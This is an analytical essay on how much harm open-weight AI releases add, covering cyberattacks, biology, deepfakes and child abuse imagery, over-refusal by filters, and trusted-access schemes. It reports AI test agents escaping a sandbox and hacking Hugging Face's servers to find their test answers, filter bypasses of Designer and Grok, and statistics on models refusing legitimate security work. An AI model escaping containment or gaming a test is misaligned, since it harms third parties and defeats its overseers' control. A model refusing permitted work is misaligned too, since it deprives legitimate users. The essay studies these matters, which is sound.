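Records of real attacks cannot show how much harm an open release adds, because they come largely from companies that host models and miss most of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites AI companies' own analyses as showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations.

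The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks attacks with open-weight models will become common. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps with many ordinary tasks could transform it. Criminals could manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them, and no AI company would see this if they ran the model privately. If he is right, tests of the hardest attacks are a poor guide to the added harm, since a model too weak to build a browser attack could still make routine crime easier. But his argument is a forecast, and hosted models also help with routine crime, as Anthropic's cases show. A fair estimate of the harm open models add would have to subtract the harm hosted models already enable.

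### Biology

Evidence on biological weapons has become more worrying but remains inconclusive. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attack would require. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. Those tests didn't establish that the models provide such help, but the result is still concerning because the companies had commercial reasons to reach a less worrying conclusion.

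None of the lag estimates measures biology separately, and AISI says its results for hacking cannot be extended to other abilities. Other evidence allows a rough inference. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model from July 2025, as having "High" biological ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. If biological ability has roughly kept pace with general ability, then some time in 2026 open-weight models passed the level at which OpenAI had thought extra safeguards necessary.

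CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also had weaker safeguards in biology. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A convincing case for or against premise 3 in biology would need experiments in which novices attempt realistic laboratory work, some using an open-weight model with its refusals removed and others using the best alternative they could actually get.

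### What a marginal comparison can miss

To continue the invented example, suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 10 successful attacks a year. Ten developers publish in turn, and each model raises the success rate by half a percentage point over the one before, which adds 5 successful attacks a year. Every release complies with the rule, but together they raise the success rate from 3% to 8%, and criminals succeed 80 times a year instead of 30.

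Wallace and colleagues give this warning about their own method. They say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any one of them making a clear jump. The obvious fix is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and to set a ceiling. A defender of open release can fairly object that this blames the tenth developer for what the other nine did, and that stopping the tenth model would prevent only 5 attacks. That is a reason to set the ceiling early, since nobody can withdraw the nine models already published.

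The same problem arises when *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the scrutiny of a release on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for models that exceed them. Open-weight models that stay five months behind would never get that testing, however dangerous open and closed models became.

A company may excuse its release by saying that somebody else would have published anyway. If two companies are about to publish equal models a week apart, each can truthfully say that its release adds one week of harm, or less than half an attack in the example. Together they add 20 attacks a year. A government that can bind both companies should compare publication by both with publication by neither, so the marginal risk of the same release can be small in the company's calculation and large in the regulator's.

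An article in Lawfare makes a broader version of the excuse. It argues that keeping models like Mythos 5 from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should instead tighten cybersecurity to prepare for a world where everyone can run such models on a desktop computer. The article may well be right that this world is coming, but the date still matters because each month of delay gives more time to tighten security. Rivals also don't always release an equivalent model quickly. A month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, none of the other open-weight models in Anthropic's private test had succeeded even once.

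The risk of very rare disasters is hard to judge from experience. If open models created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, yet there would be a 99.5% chance of five years passing without such an epidemic. Five quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence that the models were safe. Defenders of open release object that this reasoning could justify banning nearly anything, since one can always imagine a bigger disaster. They are right to ask for evidence about the probability, and researchers can gather it without waiting for a disaster by testing the separate steps an attacker would have to complete. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

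### What the lag buys defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had anything comparable. GLM-5.3's weights appeared at the end of August, so the head start lasted between four and five months.

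Delaying an open release can reduce harm even after the model is released. In the invented example, a five-month delay avoids about 8 attacks. If defenders also use that time to repair their systems, so that the open model succeeds in 4% of attempts instead of 5%, it will add 10 attacks a year instead of 20. This is the best reason to care about a lag of only a few months, but it applies only if defenders make the repairs.

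After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. The fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Once such a model is public, a flaw that defenders have fixed may be more dangerous, until users install the fix, than one that nobody has noticed. A head start for defenders therefore helps most with software that updates itself quickly, and much less with old hospital equipment.

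Months of warning help even less in biology, where defenders cannot send everyone a fix. They could use the time to improve outbreak detection or tighten checks at companies that sell genetic material, but vaccines and treatments for an unfamiliar disease usually take longer to develop and distribute.

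## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images made with open and hosted generators

People have used open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people since the Stable Diffusion leak of August 2022, whereas claims about open models and biological weapons rest mostly on inference. This abuse is therefore a hard test of premise 1, that companies' safeguards prevent serious misuse, and of premise 3, that removing them adds substantial harm. Premise 3 probably holds here, although nobody has measured the added harm. Premise 1 is weaker, because Elon Musk's company xAI fully controlled its generator, Grok, and still let users make millions of sexualised images of real people.

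A deepfake is a synthetic picture, video or recording of an identifiable person that seems authentic. This section covers the use of generators to make sexual deepfakes without the person's consent and to make images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in Britain even if they are entirely artificial.

### Why open generators suit this abuse

People can run an open image generator, like any open-weight model, without filters or company monitoring. They can also fine-tune it, commonly by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small extra file, called a model variant, that changes what the model generates. A variant can, for instance, enable the model to reproduce one person's face. Making one takes a small set of photographs and a good home computer, and anyone can then copy the file and use it offline.

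A developer can do little about this after release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people and automated systems were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month about two years after Stability AI released the filtered version 2.0.

### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how openly people share these variants. They first collected every variant labelled "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site devoted largely to image generators. An initial check showed that the label almost always meant photorealistic pictures of a real person. By the end of December 2024 there were 34,439 such variants, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

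The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer open generator from Black Forest Labs. They judged that 2,083 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one woman labeled "Celebrity" on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

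The evidence about what people did with these files is weaker. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and 14 of the 100 most downloaded variants depicted performers in adult films. But people can use the same file to make either innocent or sexual pictures of an actor. Hawkins and colleagues made no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the variants would produce. Download counts don't measure the number of users or victims either, since one person can download many files and make any number of pictures with each.

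The timing of the uploads bears on premise 3. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, even though Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years. By December they had reached almost 2,400 a month. Of the Flux variants the researchers examined, 29% were for deepfakes, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better pictures and cheap customisation drove the rise. They did not separate this from the growth of Civitai itself, but the jump is some evidence that a better open model can add harm even where a worse one is already free.

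### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. It is one of the few organisations legally permitted to look at them. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

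The newest figures for still images come from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), and the newest for British children's reports to a helpline about pictures of themselves come from ESCB (2026). The table combines them with earlier counts, including one from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
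|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI-generated abuse images (stills) | – | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Reports that contained realistic AI-generated abuse material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

The monthly number of still images was nearly three times as high in early 2026 as in 2025. The increase in videos is so large that it must partly reflect a real change, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025. It also warns that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. One newly discovered forum could add hundreds of items even if people were making no more than before. The totals also miss material that offenders keep on their own machines or send each other through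 encrypted services, because analysts cannot see it.

AI-generated material still accounts for a small share of confirmed reports. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), so fewer than one in 600 contained realistic AI material.

The Internet Watch Foundation says open-source systems remain "the tool of choice" for offenders because they run locally and nobody moderates them. In December 2025 its analysts examined one dark web forum that offered 202 specialised models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. The foundation bases its view that offenders prefer open-source systems on what analysts saw in such communities, not on a count of which model made each picture. It is often impossible to establish which model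 was used, because people can strip the identifying data from a file.

The analysts also saw offenders warning each other not to use hosted generators, including Grok's. Some forums ban members who try. Members fear that a company's records could identify them. This is the best evidence for premise 1, because it suggests that monitoring can deter people even if the company's filters are poor. It also supports premise 3, because these offenders evidently think that hosted generators are much worse for them than open models.

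### How much would have happened anyway

We can't tell from these counts how much abuse open models added, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without them. Some would have used Photoshop, as people did before 2022, or a hosted service with weak safeguards, and others would have given up. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for fake sexual images as considerable, but nobody has quantified it.

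The answer probably differs between groups of users. The forum members described above want anonymity and are willing to learn how to run a model, so open weights matter a great deal to them. Schoolchildren who make fake nudes of classmates mostly want something easy. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from a person in a photograph, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the pictures. In South Korea the following year, teenagers made up more than 80% of the people arrested over a wave of deepfakes that affected more than 200 schools, universities and the military. Users of these apps don't need to know how to run a model. If an app's operator built it on an open model, the open release reaches people who would never download one themselves, but it is unclear how many of these apps depend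 on open models.

A more radical objection is that artificial pictures might replace recordings of real abuse, and so could even reduce harm. The foundation answers that there is no evidence for this effect, and that offenders train models on pictures of real victims. It describes one survivor, now in her twenties, whose abuse as a small child was recorded by offenders. Offenders have since used those recordings to train models that people can download for free, so new pictures of her can appear indefinitely. The foundation also cites a survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. That survey cannot show that the viewing caused the contact, and it was not about AI images in particular. The harm to survivors is a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on what viewers do next.

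Realistic fakes also waste the time of people who look for children in danger. The foundation's experts can sometimes tell that an image is artificial only because they recognise the child and know the scene never happened. A girl whose classmates pass round a sexual picture of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake, so this harm would remain even if the public learned to discount fake images, as Emad Mostaque predicted.

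### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

Safeguards on hosted generators have failed too. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it about 17 hours later. The technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's free image generator, Designer, among other tools. They had found prompts that Designer's filters did not catch.

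Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its filters, but it strengthened them within days, and 404 Media reported that the prompt wordings had stopped working. The stronger filters did not affect the pictures already in circulation.

### Grok

xAI's failure was much larger, and it came from a feature that the company had chosen to offer. In late December 2025 X gave its users an easy way to have Grok alter any photograph on the network. Users asked it to undress women and children or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

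Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. Their definitions differ, so their estimates should not agree exactly, but all three found that such images were a large part of its output. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days after 29 December and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 as sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it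 studied from the last week of December, Computer Weekly reported.

The estimate for children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, which implies only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't include mistakes in judging ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the nonprofit counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, not all of which would meet the legal definition. For the same reason, comparing the 23,000 with the Internet Watch Foundation's 6,310 doesn't show that Grok was the bigger source of illegal material.

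Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, after demanding an explanation from X the week before. X introduced its own measures on 9 and 14 January, according to Newswav. The first limited the feature to paying users, which did not stop the abuse. The second, sixteen days after the launch, added technical limits on undressing people. X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

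These measures were incomplete. The separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing real people after X restricted the feature on its network. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) mentions a Reuters investigation that found Grok still making sexualised images, even when the user said that the person had not consented. xAI could have stopped nearly all of this from the first day by switching off the editing of photographs of people, but it chose to keep the feature.

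Outside pressure probably hastened the changes, but formal accountability has been slow. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In February it had to explain the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for chatbots. By mid-October it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had not announced a ruling. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, when Vergnolle called it a critical stress test for the Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms.

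### Who can stop it

Microsoft's changes reached everyone who used its service within days, while X's came after two weeks and were less complete. Nobody can change an open generator for all its users in this way. Those who can still act are model-sharing sites, app stores, payment companies, the police and the courts.

Sharing sites can keep out some abusive models when they try. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of children and said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors. For adults, the site's rules covered the example pictures on a model's page but not the model itself, so a variant made to depict a real woman was allowed as long as its example pictures followed the rules. Enforcement might not have been difficult, since only 2,804 accounts had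 uploaded all the celebrity variants, and one of them had uploaded 975.

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai closed this gap in May 2025 by banning models of real people. By July, 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still helped, because casual users would have had more trouble finding the models. But payment companies cannot pressure people who give models away, and the makers of celebrity variants had together earned only about $1,500 in tips on Civitai.

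App stores have more control over nudify apps, which need customers, than over generators that people run at home, which don't need an app store. When the European Union's ban on nudify apps took effect in December 2026, the Commission told Apple, Google and Meta to check their services for them, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

All of these outsiders can also put pressure on a hosted service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. In serious cases a British court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Every remedy available against open models is therefore also available against hosted ones, and the company can change or withdraw the service itself.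 Critics of open release are right that this added control is an advantage, but they can't assume that a company will use it before the damage is done.

Hosting can also increase the damage. A person who wants to misuse Stable Diffusion has to install it and find a suitable variant, whereas a Grok user only had to type one sentence under a photograph, on a network with hundreds of millions of users. Much of the volume came from that convenience, and hosted services are usually more convenient than open models. Premise 3 should therefore be judged by comparing open models with the particular hosted services available. If a hosted generator is as permissive as Grok was in early January, an open one adds little for users who are happy to make the pictures in public, but much more for offenders who avoid Grok because they fear its records.

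### How far this carries over to graver harms

When a model makes a sexual deepfake, the output is itself harmful. Someone who wants to spread a disease has to turn a model's instructions into a live virus, which takes skill, equipment and time, so removing a safeguard leads less directly to harm. The growth of deepfakes after 2022 is therefore poor evidence that an open language model would cause a similar growth in biological attacks. It is better evidence about fraud and harassment, where a text or voice recording can also do harm by itself.

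A company's ability to fix a hosted model after it fails is also less of an advantage when the harm is more severe. The sixteen days X took were long enough for Grok to make about 3 million sexualised images, but stopping then was still much better than never stopping, because each further day would have added more. If one successful answer could help cause an epidemic, a fix two weeks later might come too late. Safeguards against such harms have to work before the first success, and the records of Designer and Grok give little reason for confidence that they would. The British tests showed that companies guard biology more closely than other harmful content. But FAR.AI, which found universal jailbreaks for Grok so easily, included chemical and biological threats in its tests, so xAI's safeguards were probably weak for more than images.

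The offenders' fear of being traced may carry over better to other crimes. A person planning a serious crime has at least as much reason to avoid a company's records as someone making illegal images, and can do so by running an open model. Still, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the rocket builders in Yemen used Claude despite its monitoring, presumably because it was more useful to them than the open models they could have run. People making abuse images have little reason to take that risk, since open image generators are already good enough for the purpose. As open language models approach the best hosted ones, criminals will have less reason to risk being monitored.

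## What filtering costs legitimate users

Biologists, doctors and security staff have a reason to avoid hosted models, because safeguards block their requests when they resemble harmful ones. Defenders of open release count this over-refusal against premise 4, the claim that the harm of publishing a model outweighs the benefits of openness. Over-refusal is common in some fields, and in July 2026 it hampered a company that was investigating a break-in. But it is mostly a reason to improve filters and loosen them for vetted users. It justifies publishing weights mainly for people who can't send their data to a provider or wait for its approval, and they don't necessarily need the most powerful models.

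### Why filters make mistakes

Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it from a hospital's computers or to write better malware. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, use a question like this to explain why security is a hard subject for safeguards. If a defender and an attacker send the same words, a filter that checks only the words has to block both or allow both. A cleverer filter can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

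A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it appears, and the company sets the score at which the system blocks a request. A stricter threshold blocks more malicious requests but also more legitimate ones. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are.

In an invented example, a hosted model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones.

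| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
| Allowed | 50 | 979,020 |

The filter handles about 98% of all requests correctly, but fewer than 5% of the requests it blocks are malicious. If the company tightened the threshold so that the filter caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 6% of legitimate ones, it would stop 40 more malicious requests and block 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each additional malicious request stopped.

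At the original threshold, the filter blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. If each mistake wastes five minutes of a user's time, stopping one malicious request wastes an hour and three quarters in total. That is worthwhile if the malicious request was for help with growing a virus, but not if it was for an insulting poem, so a company has good reason to set different thresholds for different subjects. The calculation overstates the filter's benefit, however, because a malicious user whose request is blocked can rephrase it or go to another provider. It also assumes that every mistake wastes the same amount of time, when a few waste far more than five minutes.

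### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Early tests of over-refusal used prompts made up by researchers. XSTest (2023) contained harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). OR-Bench (2024) used a much larger set. Their results are for models that few people still use, and made-up prompts don't show how often a safeguard interferes with real work.

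Campbell and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested language models on 2,390 real conversations from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the pattern of refusals is still useful.

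| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but it seems to explain only a small share of refusals. Judging by those percentages, about one request in twenty contained such words, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them. A statistical model based on the general meaning of a request predicted refusals well, whereas one based only on alarming words and statements of authorisation did little better than chance.

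Students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). They may have been asking for more sensitive things, so the researchers tried the same requests again without these statements, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers often pretend to be authorised. Models shouldn't believe everything users say about themselves, but here honest users were refused more often when they mentioned their authorisation.

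The evidence on newer models is less systematic, and much of it concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Without its safeguards, Fable has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, so Anthropic added classifiers that send flagged requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

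That average includes many people who never ask about a sensitive subject, and people who work in biology or security would have triggered the safeguards far more often. If the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at least 97% of the flagged sessions would have been harmless.

Some of the mistakes in biology were absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model, although Fable answered it normally a day or so later. The computer scientist Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity, describes in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026) asking Fable to plan a rewrite of this program in another programming language. The classifier flagged the request at once, presumably because the description was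 full of genetics. The task was ordinary software engineering, and Patro had already done similar rewrites with help from Opus models.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier and released a new version in August. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reported that in tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable could answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unavailable for some professional research and drug development. Anthropic expects some mistakes to continue because the classifier's safety margin includes very low-risk requests.

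People subject to these safeguards at least know that they have been given a weaker model. Anthropic originally planned to secretly degrade Fable's answers for users who seemed to be developing a rival language model. It switched within days to openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8, after researchers protested that they could no longer trust their own test results. A secret restriction is worse than a refusal because the user may act on a bad answer instead of looking for a better one. This restriction also seems to have protected Anthropic's business more than the public, so a defender of open release can fairly exclude it from the benefits of safeguards.

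### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of over-refusal began with a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit real software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* puts the number of AI agents at about 1,200. They ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but from 8 July some of them got out. These agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

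Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from logs of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the logs to hosted models, but the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work.

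The staff turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs left the company.

In Campbell and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the models refused no log-analysis requests. The students' logs probably contained less attack code, and Fable's cyber safeguards are much stricter than those of any 2024 model. An average refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often models refuse in an emergency, when the material is most alarming.

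The open model, GLM-5.2, seems mostly to have helped Hugging Face understand the attack afterwards. This matters because a company cannot be sure that it has removed an intruder until it knows where the intruder has been. But some accounts exaggerate the model's role. Headlines in America and China said that it had defended Hugging Face, and the company's head of machine learning told CNBC that it had helped to contain the attack very quickly. ChinaTalk cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigations by OpenAI and by two independent research groups and found no evidence that open models gave significant defence in real time. Nobody has shown that the refusals made the damage worse. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but does not say by how long.

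Hugging Face also complained that its staff were bound by usage policies while its attacker was not. At the time, on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The model was neither, because OpenAI had turned off its own safeguards for a test. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe. The incident is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but it is not evidence that ordinary attackers escape them. Anthropic's threat report showed that many real attackers use hosted models and lose some time to refusals.

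Supporters of looser rules quickly cited the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account. Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open models. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more restrained. It advised other firms to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

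### Better classifiers and weaker substitutes

Critics of open release can reply that over-refusal is a fault in the filters that companies should repair. Anthropic's August update shows how much filters can improve in a few weeks. If the company in the invented example cut its wrongful blocks by 85%, its filter would block 2,997 legitimate requests instead of 19,980 and would still catch 950 malicious ones. About a quarter of the blocked requests would then be malicious, up from less than a twentieth. Anthropic achieved part of its reduction by allowing more kinds of request, which is only possible where the earlier rules were needlessly broad.

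Better rules can also help when a company cannot tell what a user intends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a cybersecurity request by its likely consequences. A company would estimate how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how much damage that attack could do, then compare this with the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. It would also consider the task's technical difficulty. Such a policy would probably allow the analysis of attack logs, because defenders need it constantly and it gives attackers little help. The policy could not settle whether to provide a working exploit, which would be very useful to both attackers and defenders.

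When safeguards flag a legitimate request by mistake, sending it to a weaker model instead of refusing it keeps the loss small for most users. A user loses nothing if Opus 4.8, rather than the stronger Fable, explains what protein is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the effect on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly one task in seven. If those tasks were about as hard as the rest, diverting them lowered the overall score by less than a percentage point.

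A substitute model doesn't help users if it refuses too. At Hugging Face, both Claude Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work. People whose whole job lies in a restricted subject also lose more. A virologist who pays for Fable gets the weaker Opus for nearly everything that matters to them, however harmless their purpose is.

### Trusted access

Vetting can supply the information that a filter lacks. A company that confirms a user works on a hospital's security team can loosen the filter for that person and keep it strict for everyone else. Because the filter's mistakes mostly affect a fairly small number of professionals, vetting them could prevent many wrong blocks without helping attackers, unless an attacker steals a vetted account.

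OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals go through an automated identity check, and organisations apply through an OpenAI representative. In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reported. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code, as malware work often requires. To get this model, users had to show that they worked in cyber defence as well as verify their identity, and OpenAI began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

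Two weeks later, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies at every level, including local offices. It also promised to admit other organisations, including hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. These organisations are frequent targets and can rarely afford much security staff. In September, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services.

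Anthropic has been more selective, limiting Project Glasswing to a small consortium and Mythos 5 to partners it had approved in advance. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, as saying that such help should not be reserved "for the Fortune 50". Anthropic argues that a slower approach limits what hackers can get. A small consortium is easier to watch, and its members may repair software that millions of people use. But it does nothing for a town council that has to analyse an attack on its own network, and adding members creates more accounts that criminals could steal.

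Delay is a bigger weakness than cost. An automated identity check may be quick, but a defender who needs the more permissive models must wait for a decision, and many organisations discover that they need such a model only after somebody has broken in. Rob T. Lee, who helped to write a review of the Hugging Face incident for security managers, argued on the website of the training company SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An organisation can avoid the delay by getting approval in advance, but that takes foresight, as does keeping a local model ready.

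Several groups remain outside these programmes or get less from them:

- Customers who need confidentiality. OpenAI may limit its permissive models for organisations that have arranged for it to keep no records, and for those that reach its models through another company's platform. It has less chance of spotting misuse there, so the limit makes sense, but it excludes some users with very sensitive data.
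- People in the wrong country. OpenAI's plan for governments refers to the United States and its allies. In June 2026 an American export directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as SANS also reported. Anthropic had no way to verify every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody, and restored access only after a couple of weeks of negotiation.
- Biologists. In August, Anthropic was still promising trusted access to Fable's full biological abilities. It has good reason to be careful, given the state-linked researchers it found on its platform, but an honest drug developer has to wait all the same.

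Even approved users don't get a model that does whatever they ask. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, and said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

OpenAI's programme was already five months old when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might have been able to use a permissive hosted model for the log analysis if it had arranged access beforehand. But it would have had to send the logs, including credentials for its own systems, to an outside company whose agents turned out to be the intruders.

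### When the cost justifies publishing weights

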